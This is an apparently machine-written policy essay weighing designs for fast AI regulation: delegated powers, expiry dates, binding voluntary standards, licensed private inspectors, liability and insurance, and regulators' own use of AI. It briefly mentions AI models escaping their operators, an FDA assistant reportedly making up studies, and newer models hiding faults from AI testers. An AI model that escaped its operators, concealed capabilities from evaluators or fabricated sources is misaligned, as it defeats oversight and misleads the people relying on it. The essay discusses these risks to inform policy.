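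Parson wants more arrangements like this. He argues that if governments must act while they know little, they need controls that they can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn, and that technically competent bodies should have more of the authority to make those changes. But delegation sometimes only moves the delay to another committee, as with the late technical standards for Europe's high-risk AI systems.

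Officials can act sooner on thin evidence if a rule has an expiry date. The US Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a new drug temporarily on 30 days' notice. In February 2018 it banned the whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl for two years, because chemists had been altering the molecule slightly to escape each earlier ban. Congress then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in July 2025, although scientists had objected that it also covered harmless and possibly useful chemicals. An expiry date leads to a serious review only if somebody has the job of collecting evidence in the meantime.

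Governments can act faster by making an existing voluntary standard binding. In February 2014 NIST published a framework for protecting important computer systems, which companies could adopt or ignore. In May 2017 a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. The president could decide quickly because others had already written and tried the framework, and agencies could start complying without waiting for instructions. AI companies' safety plans followed a similar route into California law. However, companies tend to volunteer only for measures they find bearable.

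**Licensed private regulators.** The government would set the results developers must achieve and license private firms to check them. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms, and the government could take away a bad inspector's licence. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed this for AI, and Amodei's plan would also let licensed outsiders test models. This approach would mainly speed up enforcement, because private firms can pay for people the government can't afford. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Congress's auditors that found a "severe shortage" of federal staff with AI expertise.

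Europe has long used private inspectors for medical devices. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality controls of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP was filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. By the time French authorities stopped sales in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. An inspector paid by the company has little reason to arrive unannounced, so a government that copies this system should assign the inspectors itself.

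**Liability and insurance.** Liability law already covers new products, so governments have much less to decide when one appears. From 9 December 2026, a European directive is due to make producers pay for injuries from defective software, including AI, even if nobody can prove negligence. Insurance can make careless companies pay some of the cost of future harm now, through higher premiums. Insurers also have a reason to look for problems, which helps get them noticed early.

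American nuclear power shows how much damage compulsory insurance can cover. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the reactor owners must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each owner has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond that total. Posner's estimate of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion, is almost 40,000 times the $16 billion limit.

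### Experts and voters

Rosen complains that Posner is addicted to the rule of experts and gives them questions that are really political. He cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people mean different things by risk. Some care most about how likely a disaster is, others about how bad it could get, and others about whether it might hurt children. Rosen thinks only political bargaining can settle such differences. A board with the power to stop "undue" risk would have to decide how much risk is undue, and it couldn't work that out from physics.

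Fischhoff reads Posner more generously, as someone who wants economics to inform these choices, not dictate them. One of Rosen's own examples shows why voters and politicians need the information. In a poll after September 2001, Americans put their chance of being hurt by terrorists within a year at 20 percent. Even daily attacks on the scale of September 11 would have killed or injured only about 1 percent of the population, so Rosen's estimate that a 20 percent risk would have taken one nearly every day is far too low.

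Expertise can also come from outside the government. Rosen describes a plan to find terrorists at American airports by mining data on travellers. Civil libertarians pointed out that a system with a 1 percent error rate would wrongly flag 3 million people out of 300 million, and the government dropped the plan. They could calculate this because they knew what the government was proposing. Outsiders can't assess the Trump administration's framework for testing AI models in the same way because it is unpublished.

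Parson concedes to Rosen that his proposals would move some power from elected bodies to technical ones, and that companies would need a way to appeal. Elected legislators could still make the political decision about how much risk to accept, leaving testers to report whether a model exceeds it. The two jobs can't be fully separated, because testers choose what to measure. But this arrangement gives testers much less power than a single board would have if it did both.

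### The state as a danger

Mises Daily's *Posner’s Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a review by J. H. Huebert for the Journal of Libertarian Studies, argues that Posner relies for protection on government, the most dangerous institution of all. Huebert cites an estimate that governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century, not counting war deaths. He adds that the US Department of Energy owns the Brookhaven accelerator and that private investors would have had little reason to build it. He proposes that the government stop paying for it.

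The history of nuclear and biological weapons supports Huebert more than Posner allows, since governments ran the programmes. But ending public funding would do little about AI, because private companies build the leading models and have many customers. Huebert also considers a billionaire who builds a private accelerator with a tiny chance of destroying the earth. He says that probably nobody should have the right to do this, because the billionaire could not confine the harm to people who had consented. By that reasoning, a libertarian could support controls on a company whose model might escape.

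His objection is still a reason to write the powers carefully. An agency that can switch off a company's product can do so in retaliation, as critics suspected when Anthropic had to withdraw its models in June 2026. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a judge would make this harder. If the powers expired on a set date, the agency would have to justify them again.

Huebert's warning is most serious for surveillance, which he accuses Posner of treating as something people might have to learn to live with. Supervising a few large data centres intrudes on hardly anyone. If training a dangerous model eventually takes only a small cluster of chips, the same policy would mean monitoring many people's computers. A libertarian therefore has a reason to prefer narrow controls now to much broader ones later, as long as the narrow ones provide some lasting safety.

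### Laws that help the companies they restrain

Dickinson's article defends doing less. He argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, and that the hurried law tends to favour companies that are already large. Each member of the public has only a small stake in any technical rule, whereas the industry has a huge one and also employs the people who understand the subject.

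Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed out their own law to head it off, partly because they could not have amended the voters' version. Industry lobbyists supplied some of the language and softened the requirements. The cost of complying was harder on small companies than on Google or Facebook, and the new privacy agency then relied on the industry to explain the law's effects. Dickinson grants that the act gave people valuable new rights and that everyone may have acted in good faith, but the law still reflected the influence of the companies that had helped write it.

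He would rely mostly on general law, such as fraud, contract and negligence law, which judges can extend to new cases one at a time. He also warns that as formal rules require more procedures to make, agencies turn to guidance and informal pressure, which are quicker but much harder for the public to see.

General law suits the harms that Dickinson discusses, such as defamation and deceptive web design, because the victim can sue and compensation helps. It suits Posner's disasters badly. It is also open to capture, since nineteenth-century judges invented the defences that protected factory owners from injured workers. The California story is also more of an argument against rushing legislation than against legislating. Congress could pass the 1938 drug law quickly without rushing it because members had already debated the bill for years. A government that expects to act quickly after an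 AI accident should debate and draft its law beforehand.

Public testing bodies with their own staff would also help, because officials could then check what a company tells them. The five designs each affect the three objections differently.

| Design | Too much power for experts | Too much power for the state | Too much help for incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated powers and standards | Worse | Worse | Worse if companies write the standards |
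| Expiry dates | Better, since legislators vote again | Better | Mixed, since each renewal is a chance to lobby |
| Voluntary standards made binding | Little change | Better until they bind | Worse, since the first companies set the terms |
| Licensed private regulators | Worse | Better, since power is spread out | Worse if companies choose their inspectors |
| Liability and insurance | Better where juries decide | Better | Better, though rich companies can outlast a plaintiff |

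Liability looks best here, but it protects least against harms that nobody could pay for. For those harms, the most promising combination seems to be delegating powers to expert officials and having those powers lapse unless legislators renew them. Officials could act between votes, and legislators would have to vote in public on whether the officials had used their powers well.

### Regulators that use AI

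AI might also help officials work faster. In May 2025 the British government reported that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into nearly the same themes that officials found. The government estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year. American agencies have had more trouble. The Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and by July employees were telling CNN that it made up studies. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's general counsel wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect.

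Even good drafting tools leave most of the delay in place. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, of which officials spend six on drafting and reading comments. Doing that part ten times faster saves 5.4 months, or about 22 percent. That saving still matters because, if AI time horizons double every 110 days, they grow about 100-fold in 24 months but only about 35-fold in 18.6. But opponents of a rule can use the same tools to flood an agency with plausible comments that it must answer.

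Dickinson doubts that better computers can give lawmakers the knowledge they need to regulate well. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that nobody can collect this knowledge, because people often don't know what they want until they have to choose. For example, he didn't know how much fire insurance he would buy for his new house until he bought it. This is a strong argument against letting an AI system plan traffic or set prices. It is weaker against a rule on models that escape their operators, because almost everyone already knows they don't want that to happen.

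Testing may be the best use of AI in government. A small institute could use AI agents to run thousands of trials on a new model during a 60- or 90-day wait, which would help officials notice problems and enforce rules faster. But the most capable agents would probably come from the companies under inspection. Officials could instead use a competitor's model or an older one whose faults they know, although an older model may miss what a newer one can hide.
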